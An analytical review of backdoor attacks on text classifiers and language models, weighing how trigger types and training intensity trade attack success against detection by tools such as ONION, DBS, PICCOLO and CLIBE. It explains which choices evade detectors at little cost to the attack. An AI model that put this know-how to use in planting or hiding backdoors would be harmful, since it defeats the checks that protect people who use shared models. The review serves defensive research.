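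τ is the trigger, θ is the model's weights, and S is the detector's score, where higher means more suspicious. CA is clean accuracy, and M measures how much of a text's meaning remains after the attacker adds the trigger. The attacker decides on the minimum levels a, c and m. An attacker who only contributes poisoned data can't set θ directly and has to guess what somebody else's training will do with the data.

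Without the condition on ASR, the problem has a useless solution, which is to have no backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) contains an example. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that people train and share instead of a whole model. The paper's detector puts 21 prefixes in front of prompts and records how often each one produces the attacker's output. For an adapter trained with five poisoned examples, the highest rate was 2%, the same as for a clean adapter, but that adapter had no working backdoor. With 15 examples the highest rate was 28%, and with 20 it was 53%. One of the 21 prefixes was the real trigger, which a defender would not normally have. At 20 examples, though, the second and third highest rates averaged about 41%, so the detector would have recorded elevated rates even without the trigger.

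### What each requirement costs

Sheng and colleagues note that a trigger should be rare in normal text, so that the backdoor doesn't activate by accident, and noticeable enough for the model to learn. A meaningless word easily meets both requirements, but fluency filters such as ONION are designed to detect such words. An ordinary word gets a lower suspicion score from the filter. But the model already associates that word with something else, so the attacker may need more poisoned examples to override the association, and clean texts that contain the word may get the wrong label.

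STRIP, RAP and DBS instead respond to the strength of the backdoor. A weaker backdoor would score lower on all three, but it would also fail more often.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, measured this trade-off for a model-based detector. CLIBE searches the weights instead of the text, and its score depends on how uniformly a small change to the weights affects clean texts. The researchers trained 20 backdoored toxicity classifiers at each of four poisoning rates. When 4% or 10% of the training data was poisoned, CLIBE caught at least 18 of the 20, with no false alarms. It caught 16 at 2% and 16 at 1%. Average ASR was 97% at the two higher rates, 90% at 2% and 85% at 1%. Lowering the rate to 1% therefore hid about two more models in 20 but reduced ASR by 12 points. That seems a poor trade for the attacker, although an ASR of 85% is still high enough for many purposes.

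When an attacker publishes a model for others to fine-tune, the backdoor also has to survive the fine-tuning. According to Cheng and colleagues, attacks designed for this mostly rely on trigger words, and many are easy to detect because of the change in perplexity.

### Why text restricts the attacker

An attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel, so they have to replace whole words or characters, and each replacement can greatly change both the detector's score and the meaning. A sentence with four replaceable words and three synonyms for each has 4⁴ = 256 versions, including the original. A computer can check them all quickly, but perhaps only ten read naturally, and none of those may score low enough to evade the detector.

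The requirement that the triggered text keep its original meaning rules out many other texts. If the attacker wants a filter to approve an insult, the triggered version still has to be insulting. A polite paraphrase would get through, but it would also get through a filter with no backdoor.

The attacker also has to choose the backdoor before knowing which detector the defender will use. A cautious attacker can replace S in the formula with the highest score from any detector the defender might plausibly have. Considering an additional detector can never lower that score, so the attacker's best possible result stays the same or gets worse. The attacker doesn't know the threshold either, since the defender sets it using private clean data. A defender can deliberately add to this uncertainty by randomising the detector. Cheng and colleagues describe a version of MNTD, the 2019 meta-classifier,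 with some random parameters, so an attacker with a copy of the method would still not have the exact classifier the defender runs.

### Four families of optimised trigger

Cheng and colleagues compared many attacks on BERT, using SST-2 film reviews and poisoning 10% of the training data. The table shows a rare-word attack and one attack from each of four families. The similarity score, out of 100, measures how close the triggered text is in meaning to the original. Their survey took some of its figures from the original papers, so small differences mean little.

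| Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy | Change in perplexity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 100.0% | 91.1% | +351 | 93.2 |
| Ordinary words | 62.8% | 91.8% | −183 | 73.1 |
| Synonym substitution | 100.0% | 91.6% | +2,066 | 50.0 |
| Several words required together | 100.0% | 90.6% | −25 | 71.9 |
| New wording for each input | 93.8% | 88.1% | −299 | 79.2 |

A negative change in perplexity means that the triggered texts scored as more fluent than the originals. This is probably because many SST-2 texts are short fragments that have high perplexity even without a trigger.

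**Ordinary words** weaken the signal ONION uses, and long phrases made of them can also be harder for a scanner to recover. Zeng and colleagues found that PICCOLO detected 38 of 40 models with a single neutral trigger word, but only 28 of 40 with long phrases chosen because they are hard to recover. The attack in the table has a low ASR, probably because it also leaves the labels of the poisoned texts correct, which makes the model less likely to learn the trigger. An attacker could choose words already associated with the target label, but Cheng and colleagues warn that this reduces the ASR and makes the text ambiguous.

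**Substitutions that fit the context** insert no word for a filter to delete. They are meant to preserve fluency and meaning, but the synonym attack did worse on both than any other attack in the survey's benchmark, including one that inserts a meaningless word. Cheng and colleagues conclude that replacing words with uncommon synonyms is an ineffective way to evade defences, though they expect large language models to write better substitutes. Even fluent substitutes could leave a repeated pattern of word choice for a model scanner to find, as PICCOLO and DBS did in nearly all their tests on this kind of backdoor.

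A trigger that requires several words together weakens any detection method that examines words one at a time. It also makes the scanner's search larger. A list of 7,000 words contains about 24 million pairs and 57 billion sets of three, although a gradient-guided search doesn't have to try them all. The attacker needs extra training examples to teach the model to ignore an incomplete trigger, and changing any one of the words can disable the trigger.

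**Wording generated for each input** contains no fixed string, which weakens the signal for word-label searches and trigger inversion. In the table, its ASR is about six points lower than the rare word's, and its clean accuracy is three points lower. Generated text can also contain traces that a detector can use. Zeng and colleagues cite Beatrix, which uses a model's internal representations to catch inputs whose trigger is a machine-written continuation.

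### Why a low score may not carry over

The next table is an invented example. It shows suspicion scores from 0 to 100 for three triggers on three detectors. Each detector raises an alarm above 50.

| Trigger | Fluency filter | Perturbation test | Model scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 25 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 75 | 55 |
| C | 45 | 60 | 15 |

Trigger A is easy to notice in the text, but random changes to the input often remove it, so the predictions vary as they would for a clean text. Trigger B reads naturally and still determines the prediction when the rest of the text changes. The wording of Trigger C varies, so the scanner can recover little of it, but it also has a strong effect on the prediction.

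An attacker who knows only about the fluency filter would choose B, which has the highest score of the three on the perturbation test. An attacker who expects all three detectors would probably choose C, because its highest score is 60, compared with 75 for B and 90 for A. Even C would set off one alarm. Using more detectors also produces more false alarms. If the two input-based detectors each refuse 5% of clean texts, together they could refuse up to 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the defender would have to raise the thresholds, and C might then pass.

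A trigger's score against one detector carries over to another only to the extent that the two detectors measure the same thing. In the 2021 comparison by Yang and colleagues, for example, nearly every IMDB review with a sentence trigger got past ONION, but hardly any got past RAP. Testing against ONION alone would have made the trigger seem very hard to detect.

Results from model-based detectors differ just as much. Zeng and colleagues compared DBS with FreeEagle, a method from image research that looks for a label the model favours unusually strongly rather than searching for a trigger. They tested both on groups of 40 backdoored models built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. On film reviews with style triggers, DBS caught all 40 and FreeEagle caught 13. On toxic comments with syntax triggers, DBS caught none and FreeEagle caught 37. False alarm rates were at most 10%.

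Human raters and automatic metrics can also rank triggers differently. In a survey described by Cheng and colleagues, 180 participants rated style triggers above word triggers for both fluency and meaning. In the benchmark, however, the style attack scored 59.4 for similarity, compared with 93.2 for the rare word, and added more grammatical errors. Of the 35 defences that Cheng and colleagues list, only seven work against style triggers and 15 against syntax triggers, although some were never tested on them.

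### Tests with an attacker who knows the detector

Zeng and colleagues ran three tests in which the attacker knew something specific about CLIBE. CLIBE's settings were the same as in its ordinary tests.

| What the attacker knew and tried to change | Backdoored models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score: make the model's confidence vary between triggered texts | 240 | Over 90% caught with machine-written continuations or style as the trigger, over 70% on average with syntax |
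| The layer that CLIBE alters: keep the backdoor out of it | 36 | 97% caught |
| The same layer: put the whole backdoor in earlier layers | 20 | All caught |

The first attack somewhat reduced CLIBE's detection rate for models with syntax triggers, which was 87.5% without any attempt at evasion. The other two attacks had almost no effect, though the third was tested only on style triggers in one dataset. Zeng and colleagues explain that CLIBE responds to the combined effect of all the layers, so moving the backdoor from one layer to another doesn't hide it.

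Guangyu Shen and colleagues tested DBS against an attacker who knew that DBS looks for a very small loss, and who therefore trained models to keep a somewhat larger loss on triggered texts. Each table cell gives detection accuracy, then ASR. Each accuracy comes from 20 models, half of them clean, so guessing would score 50%.

| Effort to raise the loss | Sentiment | Names | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
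| None | 95% / 99% | 90% / 94% | 90% / 100% |
| Slight | 90% / 96% | 90% / 94% | 90% / 96% |
| Moderate | 85% / 85% | 85% / 81% | 80% / 79% |
| Strong | 65% / 53% | 55% / 45% | 60% / 43% |

Detection accuracy and attack success rate fall together. At the strongest level of optimisation, DBS is not much better than guessing, but the attack succeeds only 53% of the time. The team concludes that such an attack is no longer effective, but that depends on the attacker. Someone who can repost a comment after a filter blocks it might be satisfied with that rate. If attempts succeeded independently, at least one of three would get through about 90% of the time.

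Loss and ASR are also less closely linked than they appear in the table. In a classifier with two labels, a triggered text counts as a success when the target label has a probability of 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.51, above the bound of 0.3 that DBS used for syntax triggers. The experiment tested one way of raising the loss, which lowered ASR substantially, and another way may lower it less.

Shen and colleagues also count the multi-word attack on which DBS reached 87.5% as adaptive. The attack exploits a weakness of DBS, but Yang and colleagues published it in 2021, before DBS existed, so they can't have designed it to exploit that weakness.

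*Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli, 2022) tested defences against the same multi-word attack. Here the defender knew the attack, but the attacker knew nothing about the defence. The defences alter every input slightly to try to break the trigger, rather than flagging texts. The table shows results for 5,000 online comments. Each method changed 30% of the content words, except ONION and back-translation (translating a text into German and back).

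| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 82.4% |
| ONION | 67.8% | 68.9% |
| Back-translation | 43.4% | 79.9% |
| Words predicted by BERT | 34.8% | 81.2% |
| One character deleted from a word | 34.1% | 80.4% |
| Synonyms with the same part of speech | 22.7% | 81.5% |

Simple probability explains much of this. If the trigger has three words and each has a 30% chance of being changed, all three survive in 0.7³ = 34% of texts, which is very close to two of the results. A one-word trigger would survive in 70%. A meaningless word has no synonyms, so it would survive synonym replacement even more often, but ONION would often remove it. Each defence therefore works well against the kind of trigger that evades the other.

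Sagar and colleagues say their defences come with no guarantee. They fixed their attack in advance, so the results don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who expected them.

### When evasion is cheap

Evading a detector without weakening the attack tends to be hard when the detector measures something the attack needs. *SpecGuard* (2026) is a detector for models that generate text using speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next words and the main model accepts or rejects them. If a trigger makes the main model write something unusual, the main model accepts fewer of the proposals. The paper's first adaptive attacker kept the triggered output close to that of a clean model. This lowered the AUC, but the ASR collapsed. A second attacker knew which draft model the defender used and trained against it. In one of these tests, the backdoor stayed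 fully effective, but the AUC was still 0.920.

The mathematical reason is that the acceptance rate is the overlap between the two models' probabilities for the next word. If the attacker wants words that the draft model would almost never choose, the overlap has to be small wherever the main model writes them. This argument is weaker if the draft model might well have written the attacker's chosen output anyway.

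A detector is easier to evade when it relies on something the attack doesn't need. Groundedness Drift flags explanations that don't fit the input, and its performance fell to around chance once Liu and Zou trained a model to give plausible ones. ONION flags unusual words, which triggers don't need either, so fluent triggers can defeat it without much loss in attack success rate.

Weight statistics are harder to classify. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt. The paper predicts that spreading a backdoor's changes more evenly through the weights would make the backdoor less effective, but it calls robustness to a fully adaptive attacker an open problem. The predicted trade-off can't count as evidence until someone has measured it.

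### Do researchers test their own detectors hard enough?

The attacks in these papers were probably not, on the whole, as strong as they could have been. In every paper, the people who designed the detector also designed the attack on it, and they had little reason to keep improving an attack that failed. Zeng and colleagues' three attackers each targeted one part of CLIBE, and none combined the methods. Shen and colleagues tried one method at a few strengths, with ten backdoored models for each. Liu and Zou, to their credit, published an attack that beat their own detector.

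Detection results can differ greatly between research groups even without an adaptive attacker. PICCOLO and DBS did very well against syntax triggers in their designers' own tests. Zeng and colleagues tested them on new BERT models with the same kind of trigger. The table shows the share of 40 backdoored models that each detector caught in each dataset, at a false alarm rate of no more than 10%.

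| Dataset | PICCOLO | DBS | CLIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 10% | 8% | 75% |
| Yelp reviews | 40% | 15% | 90% |
| Jigsaw comments | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| AG News articles | 68% | 45% | 85% |

Zeng and colleagues think the original results depended on which clean sentences the search used, because the recovered words may flip the model's predictions on one set of sentences but not another. They calculate that if the sentences are chosen at random, the recovered words have less than a 5% chance of reaching an attack success rate of 80%. A defender would need to know the trigger to choose better sentences.

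This is a serious objection, but Zeng and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, CLIBE. They judged PICCOLO by the attack success rate of the words it recovered, which may leave out the sensitivity test that its designers added for difficult triggers. But they also tuned the thresholds of PICCOLO and DBS for the best results on the test models, while CLIBE used a fixed threshold, which should have helped the older methods.

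In a more demanding test, a separate team would receive the detector's code and threshold and make many attempts to evade it, and the evaluators would report the highest ASR among the backdoors the detector missed. The average detection rate over many attacks can stay high even if one of them succeeds, and a real attacker would use only that one.

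## Does a robust trigger have to be easier to find?

An attacker would often like a trigger that still works after someone has reworded it. There is a plausible argument that such a trigger must be easier to detect:

1. Trigger inversion follows gradients, so it heads for a region of texts that produce the target label rather than for one particular string.
2. A trigger that tolerates variation has a larger region of working texts around it.
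3. With a larger region, the backdoored model behaves differently from a clean model on more inputs.
4. A robust trigger is therefore easier to find than an exact one.

If this is right, attackers have to give up some stealth to make a trigger more robust, which would help defenders. The argument holds up reasonably well for image classifiers but much less well for text, partly because "a larger region" can mean several different things.

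### Counting the triggers that work

Suppose a vocabulary has 30,000 words and the trigger is three words in a fixed order. There are 30,000³ = 2.7 × 10¹³ possible triples. If only one of them activates the backdoor, a random guess has a 1 in 2.7 × 10¹³ chance of being right. If the model accepts any of 20 words in each position, 20³ = 8,000 triples work, and the chance rises to about 3 in 10¹⁰.

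A scanner that tried 100 triples a second would need about 4,300 years on average to find the exact trigger, and about a year to find one of the 8,000. Tolerance makes a blind search roughly 4,000 times faster, but a year is still far too long for a routine check. PICCOLO, which uses gradients, scans a model in minutes.

Gradients make the search practical because a partly correct guess can lower the loss. If one correct word lowers the loss a little, the search can work on one position at a time, so a three-word trigger with 30,000 possible words per position has only 90,000 candidates to test. If the loss stays flat until all three words are correct, gradients can't guide the search, and all three words have to be guessed together.

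Where the working triggers lie therefore matters as well as how many there are. If the 20 accepted words are near-synonyms, their embeddings lie close together, and the loss probably falls gradually as the search approaches them. Twenty unrelated words would help a blind search just as much, but their embeddings would be scattered, so a gradient would be much less useful for finding them.

Text models do seem to tolerate mostly the first kind of change. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), the trigger was a famous two-word name. The backdoor still responded, though less often, when a nickname or one-letter variant close to the original in embedding space replaced one of the words. Reversing the two words or leaving one out reduced the ASR much more. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* reports a similar pattern. Replacing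 one word of a four-word phrase with a synonym left the ASR between 74% and 99.8%, far above the rate when the researchers kept only one word of another phrase.

These results favour the argument, because a gradient-guided search can exploit this sort of tolerance. In experiments on image classifiers, *Gradient Shaping* (2023) found that triggers with a wider tolerance around them were easier to invert. Other kinds of tolerance in text may not help the search. For example, a misspelling often splits a word into different tokens, so a trigger that survives misspellings could have working variants that lie far apart.

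### Backdoor distance

*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also gives a mathematical version of the claim that a larger region means more unusual behaviour. It describes a model's task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outputs. In a backdoored model's distribution, triggered inputs are more common than in a clean model's, and they come with the target label. Reese and colleagues include a later version of the theory, by the same Indiana University group, in TrojAI's final report.

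The backdoor distance d is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of input-output pairs. It runs from 0, when the tasks are identical, to 1, when they share no input-output pairs. If a coin toss decided which distribution a single pair came from, an ideal observer could guess the source correctly with probability (1 + d)/2.

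Four quantities control the distance:

- Pr(B) is the probability that a normal input belongs to B, the backdoor region. B contains the clean inputs that get the target label once the attacker adds the trigger.
- β is the weight of triggered inputs in the backdoor distribution, relative to how common their clean versions are in normal data. More poison means a higher β.
- κ is the number of times more common the clean inputs in B are than their triggered versions in normal data. A rare trigger has a large κ.
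- Δ is the difference between the two models' outputs on triggered inputs, from 0 to 1.

As long as κβ is at least 1, which means that triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoor distribution as in normal data, the theory gives these limits:

$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\Big)\Pr(B)\;\le\; d\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B),\qquad Z=1-\frac{\Pr(B)}{\kappa}+\beta\Pr(B)$$

Z only rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This example uses β = 0.5, κ = 10 and Δ = 1, which make the two limits coincide. If the trigger works on a fifth of normal inputs, Z is 1 − 0.02 + 0.1 = 1.08, and the distance is 0.5 × 0.2 / 1.08, or about 0.09. If it works on two fifths of them, Z is 1.16 and the distance is about 0.17. The ideal observer's chance of guessing correctly rises from about 55% to 59%. The table also shows the effect of changing the other quantities.

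| Case | Pr(B) | β | κ | Δ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.093 |
| Trigger works on twice as many inputs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.172 |
| Half the weight on triggered inputs | 0.2 | 0.25 | 10 | 1 | 0.049 |
| Much rarer trigger | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.091 |
| Outputs more like a clean model's | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.077–0.093 |
| The same, with a common trigger | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.020–0.100 |

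The distance depends mostly on Pr(B) and β. Making the outputs less extreme can reduce it substantially only if the trigger is fairly common in normal data. Rare words and unusual phrases have a very large κ, so the reduction for these triggers is very small.

### From tolerance to distance

The formula supports the argument only if making a trigger more robust increases Pr(B). The Indiana group asserts that it does, because a more tolerant trigger brings more inputs into B. They don't derive this step, and it doesn't follow easily from their definitions, since B contains clean inputs, not variants of the trigger. Suppose half of all reviews are negative and the exact trigger turns every one of them positive. Pr(B) is then 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 when the attacker makes the trigger tolerant of misspellings.

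Tolerance increases the number of triggered inputs, because each clean review now has many working triggered versions. This makes κ smaller in the formula, but halving κ from 10 to 5 in the starting case raises the distance only from 0.093 to 0.094.

Tolerance could still raise the distance in two ways. A trigger that works in altered forms may affect the model more strongly, and so may also flip the output on some reviews where the exact trigger failed. It may also cause what the Indiana group call side effects, which are changed outputs on inputs that don't contain the trigger, such as an ordinary review with a phrase close to it. In their account, more side effects mean a higher β. The size of this second effect depends on how often people write something similar to the trigger, so a tolerant nonsense string might add almost nothing.

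Tang and colleagues' experiments don't settle the matter, because they held this part of the theory constant. They trained 800 clean and 4,800 backdoored image classifiers on four datasets, with six kinds of attack, and ran six detectors on them. They defined detectability as the best accuracy of the six detectors, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. This score's correlation with backdoor distance was 0.98.

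Tang and colleagues divided the distances by Pr(B) to compare attacks whose regions differ in size, and they used the same β throughout. The correlation therefore concerns κ and Δ, and it can't show that a backdoor with a larger region is easier to detect. It also depends heavily on two of the attacks, since the other four all had distances above 0.9 and detectability above 0.95. A second experiment, with nine levels of distance on one dataset, gave almost the same correlation. All of these models classified images, and the researchers did not test the theory on text.

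Backdoor distance also does not measure how hard a trigger is to find. The ideal observer in the definition receives examples from the backdoored task, including triggered inputs, whereas someone who downloads a model has to search for them. In the three-word example, an exact trigger and one with 8,000 working variants could flip the same reviews and have nearly the same backdoor distance, but a blind search finds the second thousands of times faster.

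### Training intensity

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on text. The paper varies training intensity, or how strongly the attacker fits the model to the poisoned data. Benchmarks such as TrojAI's use backdoored models trained with ordinary settings, chosen to make the backdoor work well without wasting computation. A real attacker has different priorities, because training happens only once and an adequate ASR may be enough.

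Yan and colleagues compared three training intensities. Moderate training resembles that used in the benchmarks. Conservative training fits the poisoned data more lightly and stops as soon as the backdoor works, while aggressive training continues long after that point. They used two datasets (film reviews from SST-2 and posts from a hate-speech collection), three triggers (a rare word, a sentence and a sentence structure) and three detectors (PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier that examines weight statistics). The table shows the percentage of backdoored RoBERTa-Base models that each detector caught, with each cell listing the figures for moderate, conservative and aggressive training in that order.

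| Texts | Trigger | DBS | PICCOLO | Meta-classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Rare word | 100 / 100 / 90 | 95 / 50 / 100 | 100 / 60 / 0 |
| Hate speech | Sentence | 90 / 55 / 33 | 45 / 35 / 13 | 100 / 95 / 0 |
| Hate speech | Structure | 80 / 15 / 7 | 45 / 35 / 47 | 100 / 90 / 0 |
| Film reviews | Rare word | 90 / 50 / 66 | 5 / 0 / 93 | 5 / 40 / 33 |
| Film reviews | Sentence | 65 / 30 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 85 / 33 |
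| Film reviews | Structure | 25 / 30 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 45 / 95 / 33 |

Conservative training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 settings. Aggressive training also made them harder to detect in 12 settings, though not the same 12. At least one of the two reduced detection in 15 settings, and in two of the remaining three, PICCOLO already detected no backdoors under moderate training. The largest drop was on hate speech, where the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0% for all three triggers.

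Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The figures for moderate and conservative training are all multiples of 5, as they would be if each group had 20 models. If so, a five-point gap is a difference of one model. Two of conservative training's 12 successes are gaps of that size.

The attacker gave up little to evade detection. Clean accuracy stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's. Conservative training lowered the ASR by between 0 and 16 points, to between 74% and 91%. Aggressive training raised it to 100% for every trigger except the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews, where it stayed at 75%. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues and by Guangyu Shen and colleagues, a backdoor that was harder to detect usually also worked less often, whereas aggressive training reduced detection and raised the ASR.

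Yan and colleagues found much the same with other models, though they tested fewer combinations. On Electra-Base, another small classifier, PICCOLO's detection rate for the sentence trigger on hate speech fell from 100% to 22% under conservative training and 20% under aggressive training. DBS on RoBERTa-Large was a partial exception, as its rate fell from 44% to 21% under conservative training but was 47% under aggressive training. They also adapted the meta-classifier to Llama 3.2 1B, a small generative model, and tested it with the rare-word trigger on film reviews. The meta-classifier detected 77% of the moderately trained models, 17% of the conservatively trained ones and 7% of the aggressively trained ones.

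These figures cover only backdoored models, so a detector that flagged every model would score 100% in the table. High scores may therefore overstate how well a detector works, though low scores still show that it misses backdoors. Yan and colleagues don't give false alarm rates for the models in the main experiment. They do give them for a separate TrojAI test set, on which PICCOLO wrongly flagged 4% of the clean models, DBS 17% and the meta-classifier none.

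Reese and colleagues came to a similar conclusion from TrojAI's sensitivity tests. Many detectors worked despite changes in architecture and source data but were extremely sensitive to details of training, such as its length. The teams had tuned their detectors heavily for each round, which made the detectors less general.

### Wide regions, deep regions

To understand why DBS and PICCOLO failed, Yan and colleagues plotted the loss at and around the real sentence trigger. (They attribute this example to the hate-speech data in their text, but to the film reviews in the plot's caption.) The plots show that the two unusual intensities hide a backdoor in different ways.

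After aggressive training, the loss was very low at the trigger, but a large neighbourhood around it had almost no gradient to guide a search. Yan and colleagues had expected this because they thought a model that overfits to the trigger would respond to it but not to its neighbours, leaving a narrow, steep-sided hole in the loss. This is the best support in text for the claim that a trigger with a small region is harder to find.

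After conservative training, the loss still changed smoothly over a wide region around the trigger, so a search could have followed the gradient to it. But the loss at the trigger was about 5.0, compared with about 0.6 after moderate training. DBS could therefore find this trigger and then dismiss it because of the high loss, a possibility that the argument leaves out.

A loss of 5.0 is puzzling if it is an average per text. Conservatively trained models gave the target label to at least 74% of texts with the sentence trigger. In a two-label classifier, each of those successes has a loss below 0.7. For the average to reach 5.0, the model would have to give the target label a probability below one in ten million on a typical failure. Yan and colleagues may have summed the loss over several texts, or plotted an unusual model. The comparison between 5.0 and 0.6 is still informative, but the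 numbers shouldn't be converted into probabilities.

The table contains one large reversal. With the rare word on film reviews, PICCOLO caught 5% of moderately trained models and 93% of aggressively trained ones. Yan and colleagues don't explain this, but the cause is probably a test in PICCOLO's decision rule that requires a recovered word or pair to have an ASR above 90%. The real trigger's ASR averaged 78% after moderate training and 100% after aggressive training, so on many moderately trained models even the right word would have failed the test. The hate-speech results fit this explanation. For conservative, moderate and aggressive training, the rare word's ASR was 79%, 91% and 100%, and PICCOLO's detection rate was 50%, 95% and 100%.

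If this is correct, PICCOLO missed those backdoors because of a threshold, not because the region was hard to find. A defender could lower the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. Yan and colleagues suggest choosing thresholds using backdoored models trained at many different intensities. For the steep-sided case, they suggest a search that explores more, for example by backtracking. DBS already backtracks, but it caught only 7% of the aggressively trained models with a sentence trigger on film reviews.

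The meta-classifier doesn't search for a trigger, so the shape of the region doesn't affect it. It takes five statistics from each layer, such as the largest weight and the average, and compares them with those of 100 reference models. Aggressive training moved the weights much further from a clean model's than the other intensities did. In Tang and colleagues' theory, a large difference in weights is a sign of a backdoor that is far from the clean task, but it didn't make these models easy to detect. The reference models had all received ordinary training, and the aggressively trained models resembled none of them. Whatever the trigger, the meta-classifier caught 0% of the aggressively trained models on hate speech and 33% on film reviews, which suggests that its results depended on how the models had been trained.

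Yan and colleagues propose adding aggressively trained models to the reference set, which might fix this. A defender could also flag any model whose weights look unfamiliar, but this would cause false alarms on clean models with unusual training. The backdoor escaped because the reference set contained nothing like it. This weakness in the detector implies little about whether such a backdoor is hard to detect in principle.

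### Robustness and intensity are different things

Yan and colleagues' results don't isolate trigger robustness. Their evidence that aggressive training makes a trigger more specific comes from the loss around the trigger; they did not measure how often altered triggers activated the backdoors. A fairer test would run the same detectors on two groups of models matched for training intensity and ASR. One group would be trained on the exact trigger alone, with correctly labelled counterexamples containing near variants, and the other on many variants.

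Comparing different triggers in their table gives little support to the argument. A sentence structure works with almost any vocabulary, while a rare word is very specific, so if tolerance made triggers easier to find, detectors should have caught the sentence structure more often. Under moderate training, they caught the rare word more often in four of the six comparisons, the sentence structure more often in one, and both equally often in the last. DBS caught 90% of the film-review models with the rare word and 25% of those with the sentence structure.

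Yan and colleagues explain that a single rare word is easier to reconstruct than a sentence or a sentence structure, because the latter two involve common words that also occur in clean text. Zeng and colleagues also found that PICCOLO and DBS usually missed sentence-structure triggers. A structure trigger can work with new vocabulary, but that does not put the texts that activate it close together in embedding space, so a gradient-guided search may gain nothing from this flexibility.

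Reese and colleagues describe a related limitation of trigger inversion. The method assumes that the trigger is consistent and small in terms of the features the model uses, and it can struggle when several triggers lead to the same label. An attacker can make a backdoor tolerate changes in wording by training the model on many different wordings of the trigger. Similar wordings may form one large target, but dissimilar ones are closer to several separate triggers, which inversion handles badly.

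### Backdoors that seldom work

An attacker can also try to escape detection with a backdoor that works only some of the time. This takes less poisoned data, and it may be enough if many people use the model or if the trigger will appear many times. Reese and colleagues describe two tests of this idea on models that TrojAI's evaluators had trained but left out of the competition because the backdoors did not work well enough.

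The first test used question-answering models. The evaluators measured attack success with an F1 score, which compares the model's answer with the attacker's and runs from 0 to 1. Models in the competition had to score above 0.75. The rejected models, which had weaker backdoors, mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6. The evaluators then ran every detector the teams had submitted up to March 2024. Most did slightly worse on the weak backdoors, but the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors with a high AUC on the original models did not lose noticeably more than the others, so overfitting to strong backdoors doesn't seem to have been a problem.

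This result surprised the evaluators, and it counts against the idea that a weakly learned backdoor is always hard to detect. One possible reason is that the detectors respond to traces of training on poisoned data, which could be present even when the trigger seldom works. Another is that the rejected models differed in other ways. Slightly more of them scored poorly on clean questions, which would help a detector that reacts to weak models in general.

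The second test used large language models. The competition accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger had an ASR above 95%, so a rejected model could still contain a fairly strong backdoor. The evaluators found 12 models in which every trigger missed that threshold, and ran the best detectors from four teams on them. These detectors had all ranked the original models perfectly, but their results on the 12 varied widely, and the worst performed close to chance.

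A low ASR therefore doesn't predict whether a detector will miss a backdoor. The ASR of the question-answering backdoors was much further below the competition's standard than that of the others had to be to evade detection, yet the detectors did better on them. Twelve models are too few to measure an AUC precisely, but a fall from a perfect score to about chance is hard to explain as noise. The two rounds also used different kinds of model and different detectors, and the second round's detectors may have depended more on a trigger that almost always works.

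### Which detectors benefit from tolerance

Robustness does make a trigger easier for some detectors to find. STRIP, for example, replaces most of the words in a text and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Suppose a trigger has three words and STRIP replaces 70% of the words at random. If the backdoor needs all three, it stays active in 0.3³ = 2.7% of the copies, and the text will look clean. If the backdoor tolerates missing words and needs only one of the three, it stays active in 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the copies, and the predictions become suspiciously stable.

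A trigger can tolerate a great deal of rewording without containing a word that looks out of place, so a fluency filter such as ONION won't necessarily catch it. A tolerant trigger may even be harder to detect by searching for words that occur mostly with one label, because the attacker can vary the wording from one poisoned text to the next. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* raises this possibility for synonyms.

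Topic triggers are the clearest counterexample to a general trade-off. *Lethe* (2025), a paper about removing backdoors from large language models, calls attacks of this kind "triggerless" because the meaning of the text, rather than any particular word, activates the backdoor. Such a trigger is fluent and about as tolerant of rewording as possible, so it can escape both a fluency filter and a search for a fixed string.

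A robust trigger's wide region may still expose it to other detectors. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, free sampling from the model with the Harry Potter backdoor produced only one near miss in 512 texts. But the paper's anomaly score ranked that text second, 7.4 standard deviations above the average. A score that responds to near misses can use a wide region in a way that sampling alone can't. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, though, so a person would still have to recognise which of the top results mattered.

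### What an exact trigger costs

An exact trigger is hard to find by trying inputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user if a particular short phrase comes before the question. Nothing in its ordinary behaviour points to the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. According to the paper's title, however, the trigger is legible in the weights. If that holds more widely, being exact makes a trigger harder to find by testing but not necessarily by examining the weights.

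An exact trigger also causes fewer accidental activations, which gives attackers a reason to prefer one even if no detector is searching for it.

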